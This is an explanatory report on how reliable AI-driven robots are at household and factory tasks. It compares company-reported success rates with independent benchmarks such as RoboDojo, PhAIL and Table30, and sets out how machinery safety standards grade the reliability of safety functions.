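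Sunday fixed the scope and the scoring rules before the test, had a second person check every grade, and published a video of each attempt. It also broke the results down by garment. The robot folded all 98 pairs of shorts and 18 of the 19 blouses, but 19 blouses are too few to tell whether blouses are a problem.

The rate depends on a fairly forgiving definition of success. Sunday counted a fold as a success even if a sleeve stuck out by more than two inches, because it scored neatness separately, taking off one star for each kind of flaw. Nearly all the folds got at least four stars out of five, and 74% had no flaw. If only flawless folds had counted, the success rate would have been about 73%.

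极客公园 warns against comparing the 99.1% with Figure's results, because Sunday counted single garments while Figure counted sets of four towels. At 99.1% per garment, Memo would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, still well above Figure's 62%. For a load of 20 garments, the chance of folding them all falls to 84%, and the job would take about 46 minutes at Memo's average speed. Someone would also have to handle the socks and underwear, which Sunday left out because people usually pair or sort them.

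Sunday's results also show that testing a robot only in familiar rooms can be very misleading. Without large-scale pretraining, its robot succeeded in 96% of trials in places where Sunday had collected data for the task, but in only 14% elsewhere. With all the pretraining data, it succeeded in every trial in both settings. Each rate is based on 50 trials. Tests in the familiar places alone would have shown a gain of 4 percentage points from pretraining, but not the 86-point gain elsewhere.

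The test's main weakness is the choice of homes. Sunday doesn't say how many it used, and 785 folds in five homes would be much weaker evidence of how the robot will do in the next customer's bedroom than 785 folds in 100 homes. humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026) praises the disclosure but calls the test "self-graded homework", since Sunday picked the homes and the chore and did the grading.

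Well-funded startups are no longer the only ones that can make robots fold shirts fairly reliably. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026), an open project with published methods, reports 90% success on a random T-shirt after about 131 hours of human demonstrations. But an owner would notice the difference between 90% and 99.1%. With 20 shirts in a load, a robot at 90% would fail on about two shirts per load, while one at 99.1% would fail on about one in every five loads.

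### Chores that someone else chose

Physical Intelligence attempted tasks from a "Robot Olympics" devised by an outsider, who told Scientific American that they were meant to be things robots couldn't yet do but soon would. Using an outsider's tasks removes one common kind of selection, in which a company chooses what its robots are tested on. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes the company as saying that the tasks "were not selected by us".

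On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of trials and got 72% of the way through the tasks. Physical Intelligence describes the policies as "often not consistent" and says it didn't do everything it could to raise the success rate. Most tasks had less than nine hours of training data. A similar model without the company's broad robot pretraining never succeeded at any of the tasks.

The 52% is a fair indication of what a good general model can do with a hard manual task after a few days' work. It isn't a score for homes, because the company trained for each task and didn't test in dozens of unfamiliar houses. In a February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain judged some of the harder tasks "not yet reliable enough for widespread commercial deployment", whatever the method. Sunday's laundry result suggests that this is changing for single chores that a company works on for a long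 time.

### Help from a remote operator

A company can sell a home robot that isn't yet reliable if people take over when it struggles. 1X sells its humanoid NEO for $20,000 and lets owners schedule sessions in which a remote expert steers the robot through chores it hasn't learned. In September 2026, 爱范儿 reported that NEO needed a remote operator with a virtual-reality headset for almost anything moderately complex, such as getting water from the fridge, loading the dishwasher or folding a sweater. 1X trains NEO on recordings of this remote work so that the robot will need less help.

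Remote help can make sense for the customer, who wants a loaded dishwasher and may not care who loaded it. But when a robot gets such help, its owner's satisfaction is weak evidence of the robot's own reliability. Remote help also lets a stranger see inside the home through the robot's cameras, which some owners will mind more than a poorly done chore.

The success rate determines whether the business can grow. Suppose 10,000 homes each give their robot ten chores a day, and an operator spends ten minutes on each failure. At a 56% success rate, the company would need more than 900 operators working eight-hour shifts without breaks. At 99%, it would need about 21. Companies that serve businesses also need to limit how often operators step in. One Physical Intelligence customer lists less fatigue for its "remote intervention team" among the benefits of a newer model.

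An operator who takes over after a failure can finish the chore but can't undo harm the robot has already done. If a robot knocks over a pan of hot oil, the call for help comes too late. An operator who watches the whole time might prevent the accident, but then the robot saves no labor.

### How many failures a year?

Ten chores a day add up to 3,650 a year. The table shows how many would fail if every chore had the same success rate. One failure in 1,000 is also assumed to be harmful.

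| Success rate per chore | Failures a year in one home | Harmful failures a year in 100,000 homes |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | About 1,600 | About 160,000 |
| 99% | About 37 | 3,650 |
| 99.9% | About 4 | 365 |

The number of chores is a guess, but the assumed share of failures that are harmful is much less certain. If one failure in 100 were harmful, 100,000 homes at 99% success would have 36,500 harmful failures a year. If it were one in 100,000, they would have about 37. The share probably also differs between chores, since a robot can do much more damage with a kettle than with a towel. It may even rise as a robot improves, if developers fix the frequent, harmless failures first. The table also leaves out harm during successful chores, such as when a robot makes the bed but injures a pet.

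Existing tests are too small to show how often home robots cause harm. If a robot succeeds at 99% of chores and one in 1,000 of its failures is harmful, it causes harm once in 100,000 chores. To show a rate below that with 95% confidence, a company would need about 300,000 chores without any harm. Figure says it has built more than 350 Figure 03 robots, according to 极客公园. If 350 of them each did ten chores a day, they would complete 300,000 chores in about three months. After a test of 420 trials without any harm, the same confidence level would only show that the robot causes harm less than once in 140 chores, which could still mean every two weeks in a home with ten chores a day.

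### When a mediocre robot is still useful

Harmless failures cost the owner time, and a robot can fail often and still save more time than it wastes. Let h be the minutes that the chore takes by hand, c the extra minutes needed to clean up after a failure, s the minutes spent checking on the robot each time, and p the success rate. If the owner does every failed chore by hand, the robot saves time when

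p > (c + s) / (h + c)

Suppose a person takes two minutes to fold four towels and half a minute to check the robot's work. If the robot fails, the person spends a minute untangling the towels and then folds them by hand. The robot saves time on average only if its success rate is above 50%. Figure's 62% would save about 20 seconds per set of towels. If a failure took ten minutes to clean up, for example because the robot had knocked over a plant, the break-even rate would be 87.5%.

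A robot can fail far more often at long chores and still save time. If a chore takes 30 minutes by hand, with the same one-minute cleanup and half-minute check, a robot would save time at any success rate above 5%. This is a good reason to care more about the range of chores a robot can do, and how well it works in different homes, than about the last few percentage points of success on any one chore. Strict scoring can also understate how useful a robot is, since one that puts away 14 of 15 toys fails the trial despite doing nearly all the work.

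Retrying also helps. 爱范儿 compares the robot to a child who needs several tries to make a bed. If a robot succeeds 56% of the time and failures are independent, it would succeed at least once in three full attempts 91% of the time. The extra time matters little if nobody is home. But the robot would have to recognize that it had failed, and if it fails to make a particular bed once, it may well fail on all three attempts.

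A writer for 爱范儿 imagines that a robot able to do 10 to 12 chores with 80% to 90% success would be enough to make limited home trials attractive. Sunday argues instead that a robot with 60% reliability at everything may be less useful than one that does a few valuable chores well. That view suits Sunday's own product, but which view is right depends on the kind of failure. At 85% success, a robot doing ten chores a day would fail three times every two days on average. That is tolerable if each failure is a crumpled towel, but an owner who has to check every result for a hidden problem, such as a stove left on, saves little time on any chore.

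### Why severity matters more than the average

The harm from a robot's mistake at home depends largely on where it happens and who is nearby, but a success rate doesn't measure either. A robot that leaves a toy on the stairs, where someone could trip and end up in the hospital, gets the same score as one that leaves it under the sofa, where it is only a nuisance.

Figure's three chores involved toys, towels and pillows, which rarely break or hurt anyone, so a robot could drop hundreds of them without causing damage. Kitchens contain glass, knives, boiling water and hot stoves, and an equally clumsy robot would do much more harm there at the same success rate. Zhao asked why Figure showed Helix 02 handling only plastic tableware. According to 极客公园, Adcock answered with a video of the robot handling glass. The video shows that the robot could do it, but not how many glasses it would break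 in a year, which an owner would want to know.

Factories can train workers and use fences to keep them away from robots, but small children and pets at home don't follow instructions. They are also most likely to be on the floor, where a robot's cameras may have trouble seeing them. One of the disturbances Sunday filmed was a child playing with Lego next to the robot while it worked. This is a sensible test, but a few visits would probably miss a danger that appears once in 10,000 visits.

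How reliable a robot must be also depends on its body. Figure 03 weighs 61 kilograms, stands 173 centimeters tall and walks at up to 1.2 meters per second, according to Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. If it walked into someone at full speed, it would carry about 44 joules of energy. If it toppled over and its center of mass dropped by 75 centimeters, it would release about 450 joules, ten times as much. Cutting the power stops a robot on a wide wheeled base, such as Memo, but makes a two-legged robot fall, so an emergency stop on a staircase or beside a toddler could itself be dangerous. Soft coverings like those on Figure 03 help with bumps and pinched fingers but do much less against the weight of a falling machine.

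When a factory robot stops, a technician can often restart it in five minutes, and the failure costs a few dollars. A household has no technician, so the same failure could leave a 61-kilogram robot lying across the hallway, trapping an elderly owner who can't move it or get past it.

### Incidents and allegations

Even a simple robot can hurt someone while doing its job. In 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked up the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and emergency workers had to free her. The vacuum was working as designed, picking up whatever lay on the floor, so a cleaning test might have counted the run as a success until the brush jammed.

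In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure, sued the company in a federal court in California. He alleges that Figure fired him in September 2025, shortly after he complained that its robots were dangerous. According to the complaint, he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. Figure responded that it had fired him for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court.

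A complaint presents one side's account, and a dismissed employee has reasons to make a former employer look bad, while the employer has reasons to deny the claims. The alleged events also took place about a year before Figure published its test in the 30 homes, so they don't show how the current robot behaves. But the allegations can't be settled by a success rate either. Figure counted safety interventions as failed trials, so a robot that swung its arm at someone's head would count the same as one that ran out of time while holding a towel. Readers would learn more about the robot's safety from the number of safety interventions among the 183 failures, and what the robot was doing each time, than from the 56% success rate.

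### Three limits instead of one

A home therefore needs a separate limit for each kind of failure. The limits below are examples, and an owner or regulator might reasonably choose others. The table again assumes ten chores a day in each home, and the test times assume 100 test homes.

| Kind of failure | Example of a tolerable limit | Highest tolerable rate | Chores without such a failure needed to show it (95% confidence) | Time needed |
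|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chore left undone | Once a week in each home | 1 in 70 chores | About 210 | Less than a day |
| Broken plate or similar damage | Once a year in each home | 1 in 3,650 chores | About 11,000 | 11 days |
| Serious injury | Once a year across 100,000 homes | 1 in 365 million chores | About 1.1 billion | 3,000 years |

The first limit amounts to a success rate of about 98.6%. Sunday's robot would meet it if each garment counted as a chore, but Figure's robot would fall far short on all three of its chores. A company with a few hundred robots could test the second limit within weeks, but it would have to record every broken plate, even those broken during successful chores.

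No company can test the third limit before it sells the robot. Even with 100,000 customers, confirming it would take three years without a serious injury, and the customers and their families would be the test subjects. Manufacturers therefore have to keep such injuries rare mainly by limiting the robot's weight, speed and force and by adding safety functions that work even when the policy makes a mistake.

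## What do independent tests find?

In independent tests, the best openly available models fail at most of what they attempt. The top success rate on real-robot tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark is 12.8%. On PhAIL, which tests a common warehouse job, the best model moved about half the items before time ran out. Companies report success rates of 98% or 99% for their own robots, but mostly for different models, on different tasks and after much more training.

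A test is independent if whoever runs it didn't build the model, so the same benchmark can be independent for some models and not for others. The scores below have dates because developers keep adding new entries to most of these leaderboards.

| Test | Who runs it | Who picks the tasks | Who scores, and do they know which model is running? | Trials per model | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
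| RoboDojo, real robots | A nonprofit foundation with universities | The research team | Three people, who don't know | 180 | 12.8% success (July 2026) |
| PhAIL | Positronic Robotics, a company | The company | An operator, who doesn't know | 118 to 165 runs of several items each | About 7 times slower than a person steering the same arm (May 2026) |
| Table30 | Dexmal, a company, with Hugging Face | The organizers | A tester; the standard procedure has no blinding | 300 | 42.7% for an outside model (October 2025), 62.0% for Dexmal's own (February 2026) |
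| RoboArena | A network of university labs | Each evaluator | The evaluator, who doesn't know | Varies | A ranking, not a success rate |
| BEHAVIOR challenge | Stanford | The organizers | Software | Simulated runs only | About 26% with partial credit (2025) |

### RoboDojo's real-robot tasks

Chen and colleagues chose 18 tasks for RoboDojo, six for each of three types of two-armed robot. Some need one skill, such as putting the cap on a pen. Others have many steps, such as laying a steak and a knife on a cutting board, filling a pot with vegetables and shrimp, moving it to the stove and covering it.

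A nonprofit foundation called AI MMLab Club maintains the leaderboard with university partners, and companies may not fund the official evaluation or help run it. But the testers aren't fully independent of the models, because one of the project's leaders also co-authored EventVLA, a model that RoboDojo tested in simulation, though it finished only 11th of 30.

Four operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by steering the robot. The team fine-tuned each model on these recordings, once for each type of robot, and gave it ten trials per task. Before each trial, a person matches the scene to a saved layout. Three people score the video separately, without knowing which model they are watching, and the team averages their scores. It publishes the videos and lets developers appeal. The official procedure includes a second test on hidden layouts to catch models that developers have tuned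 to the public ones.

In the standings of 3 July 2026, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 came first of ten models, with 23 successes in 180 trials (12.8%). If the trials were independent, the confidence interval would run from about 8% to 19%. Nearly half of the successes came from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright, and the model failed every trial on seven tasks. InternVLA-A1 came second with 7.2%, and the other eight models scored between zero and 4.4%.

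Expert operators steering the same robots succeeded in every trial. Each had practiced for more than 1,500 hours and helped record the training data, so an ordinary person would probably do worse. But their success shows that the arms are capable of the tasks.

The overall scores are also repeatable. The team tested three of the models three times each, and the standard deviation of each model's overall success rate was at most 1.3 percentage points. Scores on single tasks varied much more. For π0.5, the standard deviation on putting objects into a safe was 23 points, so a model's overall score is far more trustworthy than its score on any one task.

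### New scenes and new instructions

RoboDojo also tested 30 models on 42 simulated tasks, usually with 150 trials per task. The best model, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, averaged a success rate of 8.8%, compared with 76% for human experts controlling the simulated robot with virtual-reality equipment.

Twelve of these tasks test models in a standard scene and in changed ones with new backgrounds, lighting and objects and up to 25 pieces of clutter. Scores include partial credit, and the changes cut them by more than 65% for 28 of the 30 models. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA fell from 22.0 out of 100 to 1.6. Spatial Forcing, a variant of π0.5 with extra training in spatial perception, kept the most points, falling from 21.3 to 7.0. Of the two exceptions, RDT-1B lost 64.6%, and the other scored almost zero even in the standard scene.

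The training data explains part of the drop. All the demonstrations of these 12 tasks were recorded in the standard scene, and the team added only 100 recordings of unrelated movements in varied scenes. A company that expected clutter would have collected demonstrations with clutter. The result therefore shows the risk of training a robot at one tidy table, but it does not establish a limit on what more varied training could achieve.

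Another eight tasks had no demonstrations. They required skills that the models had practiced elsewhere, such as grasping, but had new goals. The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 1.7% of these trials, while the human experts succeeded in 80%. This result is more discouraging than the 12.8% for anyone hoping to give a robot a new chore just by describing it.

The recordings also show that models often fail to detect their own mistakes. In a task to insert a card into a slot, many models failed to pass the card between hands or line it up, but still made the inserting motion.

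### How PhAIL turns times into a score

In PhAIL, a robot arm moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, a job that warehouses already pay people to do. Arkhangelskiy designed the scoring method and works at Positronic Robotics, which runs the benchmark on its own robot software. The company has a commercial interest in robot evaluation, but none of the four models tested is its own.

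All four models learned from the same 13 hours of demonstrations at the same station. During testing, software picks the next model at random, and the operator doesn't know which one is running. A reviewer later marks the time of each placement in some of the videos. The reviewer may recognize a model by how it moves, but can't change the operator's count of successes.

The score is based on the time the robot takes to place each item, counted from the previous placement. An attempt still going when the run ends counts as neither a success nor a failure, because the robot might have finished it. An item gets an infinite time if it lands out of reach, stays on the table, or leads to a safety stop.

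Suppose a robot handles five items. It places three of them, after 10, 20 and 40 seconds. A run ends 30 seconds into its attempt at the fourth, and it drops the fifth on the floor. Simple counting gives a success rate of 60%. PhAIL instead uses the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers often use when patients leave a study early. Two other items had also not been placed within 30 seconds, the one that took 40 seconds and the one the robot dropped. Since one of those two succeeded, the unfinished attempt counts as half a success, and the estimate rises to 3.5 out of 5, or 70%.

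Applying this method at every moment gives a curve F(t), the estimated share of items placed within t seconds. A fast robot's curve rises early, and a robot that loses items has a curve that levels off below 100%. The average time per item, with a cap of 240 seconds, is the area above the curve:

M = ∫₀²⁴⁰ (1 − F(t)) dt

In the example, M is 90 seconds. The main score, called human-relative throughput, is a person's average time divided by the robot's. If a person steering the same arm needed 9 seconds per item, the robot would score 10%.

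| Controller | Average time per item, capped at 240 seconds | Human-relative throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Person steering the arm | 10.5 seconds | 100% |
| π0.5 | 77.7 seconds | 13.8% |
| GR00T N1.6, from NVIDIA | 77.2 seconds | 13.3% |
| ACT, trained only on PhAIL's data | 100.9 seconds | 10.5% |
| SmolVLA, from Hugging Face | 165.8 seconds | 6.4% |

The best models were about seven times slower than the person. Lost items account for only a small part of the gap. The robot running π0.5 dropped 4.2% of items outside the workspace, and counting each as 240 seconds adds about 10 seconds to its average.

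The person steering the arm was also slower than someone working by hand. According to Positronic's launch announcement, *Introducing PhAIL*, a person moves 1,331 items an hour by hand and 330 by steering the arm, while the arm moved 64 when π0.5 controlled it. The robot was therefore about 20 times slower than a person working by hand.

Which model comes first depends on how the tester summarizes the curve. π0.5 leads on human-relative throughput, which weights the four kinds of object equally, and GR00T leads on the average time over all items. GR00T also places the most items within 30 seconds. But ACT has the highest chance of placing an item faster than the person does, at 13%, because it works quickly when it succeeds.

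Comparing whole curves also takes fewer trials to detect a difference than comparing success rates. Arkhangelskiy measures the largest vertical gap between two models' curves for each of the four kinds of object, then averages the gaps. With 25 runs per object, this test had at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference between GR00T and ACT. Comparing success rates at 30 or 60 seconds had less than an 80% chance, even with 30 runs per object. No test could distinguish π0.5 from GR00T, so the results don't establish which of the two ranks first.

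### An assist every four minutes

Positronic also reports the mean time between failures or assists, which was 4.0 minutes for π0.5, 3.9 for GR00T, 3.6 for ACT and 2.7 for SmolVLA. It concludes that even the best model needs an operator's help every four minutes. At that rate, a robot would need help 15 times an hour. If each intervention took a minute, an operator who spent half their time helping could look after only two robots.

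The real need for help might be lower. Arkhangelskiy's formula divides the average time per item by the share of items that the robot hasn't placed by the time limit:

mean time between failures or assists = M / (1 − F(time limit))

Runs typically have eight items and a four-minute limit, and most end because time runs out. An item the robot would have placed a minute later counts the same as one on the floor. Arkhangelskiy shows that the figure rises when the limit is longer, even though the robot is no better. Operators had to trigger a safety stop in fewer than 5% of π0.5's runs. The four-minute figure therefore reflects how often the robot fell behind the test's schedule more than how often a warehouse worker would have to rescue it.

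### Table30, RoboArena and BEHAVIOR

Table30 consists of 30 tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer, folding a dishcloth and watering a plant. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the testing service behind it. Developers keep their models on their own computers and control Dexmal's robots over the internet. This makes the test easy to enter, but the organizers can't check which model is moving the arm, or even whether a person is steering it. They rely on the developers' honesty and publish recordings of the runs.

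Before settling on a procedure, they had three kinds of testers run two of the tasks. The models' own developers got better results than the other testers. After seeing where the robot succeeded, the developers placed objects in those spots more often, although the placement looked random. Testers now line up the live camera picture with a saved image, as RoboDojo's testers do.

In October 2025, π0.5 succeeded in 42.7% of trials when the organizers trained a separate version for each task. When volunteers trained one version for each type of robot, with about 50 demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 17.7%. Success varied widely between tasks. The separately trained versions succeeded in all ten trials on three tasks and failed every trial on seven others.

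RoboArena, which Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues introduced in 2025, has no fixed list of tasks. Evaluators at different universities make up their own, run two policies one after the other from the same starting point, and judge which did better without knowing which is which. This variety makes it hard for a developer to tune a model to the test. A rating formula similar to the one for chess players turns the judgments into a ranking. In the chess version, a policy that is rated d points higher wins with probability

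1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

However, such ratings don't show how often a robot succeeds. If evaluators pick a winner only when one policy succeeds and the other fails, a policy with a 20% success rate beats one with 10% in 69% of decided comparisons. A policy with 90% beats one with 80% exactly as often. Both pairs are therefore about 141 points apart, although a buyer might accept the second pair for some jobs and would be unlikely to accept the first.

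The BEHAVIOR challenge tests long household chores in simulation. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by Q-score, the share of a chore's sub-goals that the robot achieves. If a chore has several acceptable end states, the score uses the one the robot came closest to. The 2025 winner scored about 26%. Because this score gives partial credit, the leaderboard also has a column for chores the robot completed in full.

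A company can also run a credible test of its own models. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 ranks 15th on the leaderboard of RoboLab, a simulated benchmark that NVIDIA created, with 87 successes in 1,200 runs (7.2%). This low ranking makes it unlikely that NVIDIA designed the benchmark to favor its own products.

### One model, six scores

π0.5 has taken more of these tests than most models, and its results range from 7% to 98%.

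| Test | Result for π0.5 | Training for the test |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated) | 97.7% | Demonstrations of the same tasks in nearly the same scenes |
| PhAIL | 48.5% of items moved | 13 hours of demonstrations with four kinds of object |
| Table30, one version per task | 42.7% | Up to 1,000 demonstrations per task |
| Table30, one version per robot type | 17.7% | About 50 demonstrations per task |
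| RoboDojo, real robots | 12.8% | 100 demonstrations per task |
| RoboDojo, simulated | 6.9% | 100 demonstrations per task, but none for eight tasks |

The LIBERO result comes from tests by Grachev and colleagues. None of the six numbers is the model's true reliability. The two Table30 results come from the same robots and tasks, but one is more than twice the other because the training differed. π0.5 succeeded at stacking bowls in ten of ten trials in Table30 and six of ten in RoboDojo's real tasks, though with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

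### Why DM0 scored 37% and zero

DM0 is a vision-language-action model from the Chinese companies Dexmal and StepFun. According to *DM0* (2026), it succeeded in 37.3% of Table30 trials when one version handled many tasks, and in 62.0% when a separate version was trained for each task. On RoboDojo's real robots, it failed all 180 trials. RoboDojo trains one version per type of robot, so 37.3% is the fairer comparison. A run of 180 failures implies a true success rate below about 1.7%, so bad luck can't explain the difference.

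Harder tasks explain only a little of DM0's drop. As a generalist, π0.5 went from 17.7% on Table30 to 12.8% on RoboDojo, a drop of about a quarter. If DM0 had dropped by the same proportion, it would have scored about 27% on RoboDojo.

Light training is a more plausible explanation. For each type of robot, Chen and colleagues trained DM0 on 1.6 million samples (50,000 steps of 32 samples each), compared with 7.7 million for π0.5. A sample is one moment from a demonstration. On average, DM0 went through the demonstrations about three times and π0.5 about 14 times. DM0's developers used 50 million samples in their own final training stage. But light training can't be the whole explanation either, because GalaxeaVLA went through the data only four times and still came third, with 4.4%.

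The robots differed too. DM0's developers trained it partly on their own recordings from all four types of robot used in Table30. RoboDojo uses ARX X5 arms, which come from the same manufacturer as one of Table30's robots, and Piper and Piper X arms, which DM0's developers don't mention. DM0 failed on all three types of arm.

DM0 most likely could not control the unfamiliar arms properly, because it had too little training on them or because of a mistake in connecting it to them. The best evidence is the way it failed. Chen and colleagues saw unstable control signals and erratic movements that needed close monitoring or a safety intervention. DM0 also earned no partial credit in any real trial, although RoboDojo gives points for completing single steps. A capable model facing slightly harder tasks would at least have picked up a few objects.

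The zero therefore shows only that DM0 didn't work with this training on these robots. The 37.3% also has a weakness, because Dexmal both built the model and runs the test. Nothing suggests that Dexmal cheated, but it knew the robots and tasks better than any outside developer could. Dexmal could resolve much of the uncertainty by training DM0 for RoboDojo itself and submitting the result.

### Company claims beside independent results

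The table below compares the main company claims from factories and homes with the independent results. "None known" means no outside tester is known to have published a success rate for that system.

| System | Company's own result | Independent result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's factory robot | 98% at loading nuts | None known |
| CATL's connector robot | 99% | None known |
| PIABOT's factory robot | No errors in 2,283 tasks | None known |
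| Neuromeka's soldering robot | 99.4% of cable operations | None known |
| Dyna's napkin-folding robots | 99.4% of napkins | None known |
| Sunday's Memo | 99.1% of garments | None known |
| Figure's Helix 2.5 | 56% of household trials | None known |
| Physical Intelligence's models | 52% on tasks that an outsider devised | For π0.5: 12.8% on RoboDojo, 42.7% on Table30, 48.5% of items on PhAIL |
| Dexmal and StepFun's DM0 | 37.3% or 62.0% on Table30 | 0% on RoboDojo's real tasks |

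All the claimed success rates above 90% are for systems with no known independent test, and nobody outside the companies has published a count of the systems' failures. The claims may still be true. Neuromeka and Sunday published enough detail for readers to check much of their reasoning, and some of the other companies have paying customers.

The table is also unfair to companies that share their work. Physical Intelligence and Dexmal released models that anyone can download, so outsiders could test them and publish low scores. Xiaomi also released a model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which succeeded in 3.9% of RoboDojo's real trials. The model ran on different arms and had different training from the factory robot, so that score doesn't test the 98% claim. Figure and Sunday sell complete robots and keep their models private, so outsiders can't include those models in such comparisons.

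RoboDojo's rules do little to attract such companies. Developers can take the test privately, but to get a verified place on the leaderboard, they have to release the model and its training code. This makes results easy to check, but few companies will give away their main product for a ranking. Private testing also lets developers withhold poor scores. Time is not much of an obstacle, since all 180 real trials for one model take about three and a half hours.

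### Does a low benchmark score refute a 98% claim?

A low average success rate is partly a result of how researchers pick tasks. A benchmark can't rank models if they all succeed 98% of the time, which is what happened with LIBERO. Yakefu and colleagues chose tasks ranging from very easy to difficult so that both weak and strong models would have room to improve.

Benchmark models also get little training for each job. RoboDojo provides about one hour of demonstrations per task, while Hugging Face's shirt-folding project needed about 131 hours to reach 90% on a single chore. Arkhangelskiy used each model's default training settings to keep the comparison simple, and calls this "not best practice for production deployment". A company with one station to automate can spend months collecting data there, adjusting the gripper and fixing each common failure.

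The benchmark results suggest that such specialization works. On Table30, training a separate version for each task raised the success rate of π0.5 from 17.7% to 42.7% and that of DM0 from 37.3% to 62.0%. On PhAIL, the models moved 50% of the wooden spoons, for which they had 340 minutes of demonstrations, and 27% of the batteries, for which they had 134. But PhAIL has only four kinds of object, and spoons may be easier to grip, so the extra data may not explain the difference.

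The reply is therefore right about the narrow claim. Xiaomi's 98% success rate at loading nuts could be accurate despite the score of 12.8% on 18 unfamiliar tasks, because the company controls the parts, the lighting and the training at that one station.

Specialization works less well as a general defense of low benchmark scores. Moving items between bins is ordinary warehouse work, and PhAIL's models were trained at the same station where they were tested. Even the best two left about half the items behind, and their limited training is a more reasonable excuse for that than the difficulty of the task. If reaching 98% takes months of work at one station, the figure is weak evidence of how the robot would perform at another. A company that blames a low benchmark score on a lack of specialization can't also present the 98% as proof of a general-purpose robot.

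The reply also gives no reason to believe the 98%. The only way to check it is to count failures at the station itself. A rough check could consist of 100 independent trials, which would take less than two hours at one minute each. Suppose an outsider watches them and accepts the claim if the robot fails at most four times. A robot that truly succeeds 98% of the time would pass about 95% of such checks, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would pass about 2% of them.

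## What do safety standards require, and does a success rate count towards them?

Machinery safety standards set no minimum success rate. They require manufacturers to work out how a machine could hurt someone, remove as much of the danger as they can, and limit how often the safeguards against the remaining danger may fail. A robot that drops every tenth part can meet these standards, and a near-perfect success rate isn't enough to meet them. The policy's reliability matters much more for safety when switching the robot off doesn't make it safe, as with a humanoid that needs power to stay upright.

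### From hazards to required reliability

The basic method comes from ISO 12100, a standard for all machinery from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains how the method works in practice.

The designer first defines what the machine is for, how long it will last and how people might misuse it. The designer then lists the hazards in every phase of the machine's life, including setup, cleaning and clearing jams, when people reach into places they normally avoid. For each hazard, the designer estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, assuming at this stage that the machine has no protection.

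If the risk is too high, the designer has to reduce it in a fixed order. The best solution is to change the machine itself, for example by using a weaker motor. If that isn't enough, the designer adds guards and protective devices, such as a fence or a light curtain that stops the machine when someone reaches through it. Warnings and training come last. Hauke and colleagues accept them as the main protection only in exceptional cases, when technical protection isn't economically reasonable.

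A fence works without electronics, but a light curtain protects nobody unless its sensor, the controller and the switches that stop the motors all work. Together, these parts perform a safety function. A second standard, ISO 13849-1, grades how rarely a safety function fails dangerously, using performance levels (PLs) from a to e. The designer finds the required level by asking how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way:

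| Possible injury | Exposure | Level if people can avoid the harm | Level if they hardly can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight, normally heals | Rare and short | a | b |
| Slight, normally heals | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Permanent or fatal | Rare and short | c | d |
| Permanent or fatal | Frequent or long | d | e |

Exposure counts as frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, and it counts as long if they spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. Hauke and colleagues apply the method to a machine that cuts stacks of paper. The operator's hands go under the blade in every cycle, the blade falls too fast to dodge, and it could cut off a hand, so the safety functions need PL e. A powerful robot arm that a worker approaches once an hour for a minute would need PL d if the worker could hardly avoid being hit.

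### What a performance level allows

Each performance level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A parallel standard, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) instead. Pilz, a maker of safety controls, publishes a comparison of the two scales.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures, running nonstop | Matching SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
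| a | 1 in 100,000 to under 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 to 11 years | None |
| b | 3 in 1 million to under 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years | 1 |
| c | 1 in 1 million to under 3 in 1 million | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to under 1 in 1 million | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to under 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

A failure is dangerous if the safety function would no longer protect someone who needed it. A light curtain that stops the robot for no reason has also failed, but safely. At the highest failure rate PL d allows, a single robot's protective stop would fail dangerously about once in 114 years of continuous running. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would have about nine dangerous failures a year.

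Engineers calculate these rates from data on the components, because measuring them directly would take the millions of failure-free hours worked out earlier. If a safety function depends on several parts, they add up the parts' failure rates. Hauke and colleagues warn that the total can become too high when opening a door has to stop many drives at once.

This is a problem for humanoids because they have many joints. Suppose a humanoid has 30 motor drives, and each fails to stop on command once in 20 million hours. A function that has to stop all 30 would fail once in about 670,000 hours, which is too often for PL d even before counting the sensor and the controller. Under the standard, designers can count only the drives that endanger a person at a particular spot, but a humanoid can move many of its joints towards the same person. A single switch that cuts power to every joint would avoid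 the need to add up the drives' failure rates, but the robot might then fall over.

A low calculated failure rate isn't enough to achieve a performance level. Designers also have to guard against systematic failures, which come from mistakes in the design, software or installation. Such a mistake exists in every copy of the machine until someone corrects it. Most errors of a learned policy are closer to systematic failures than to a worn-out switch. A policy that can't detect glass doors will fail at them on every robot that runs it, and data on component lifetimes wouldn't reveal the problem.

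The standard's fourth edition came out in 2023. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025) updates the German guide to match it, and the scale still runs from a to e.

### Backups and fault detection

Designers usually reach the higher levels by giving a safety function two separate channels that can each stop the machine. This redundancy works well only if something also detects when one channel has failed.

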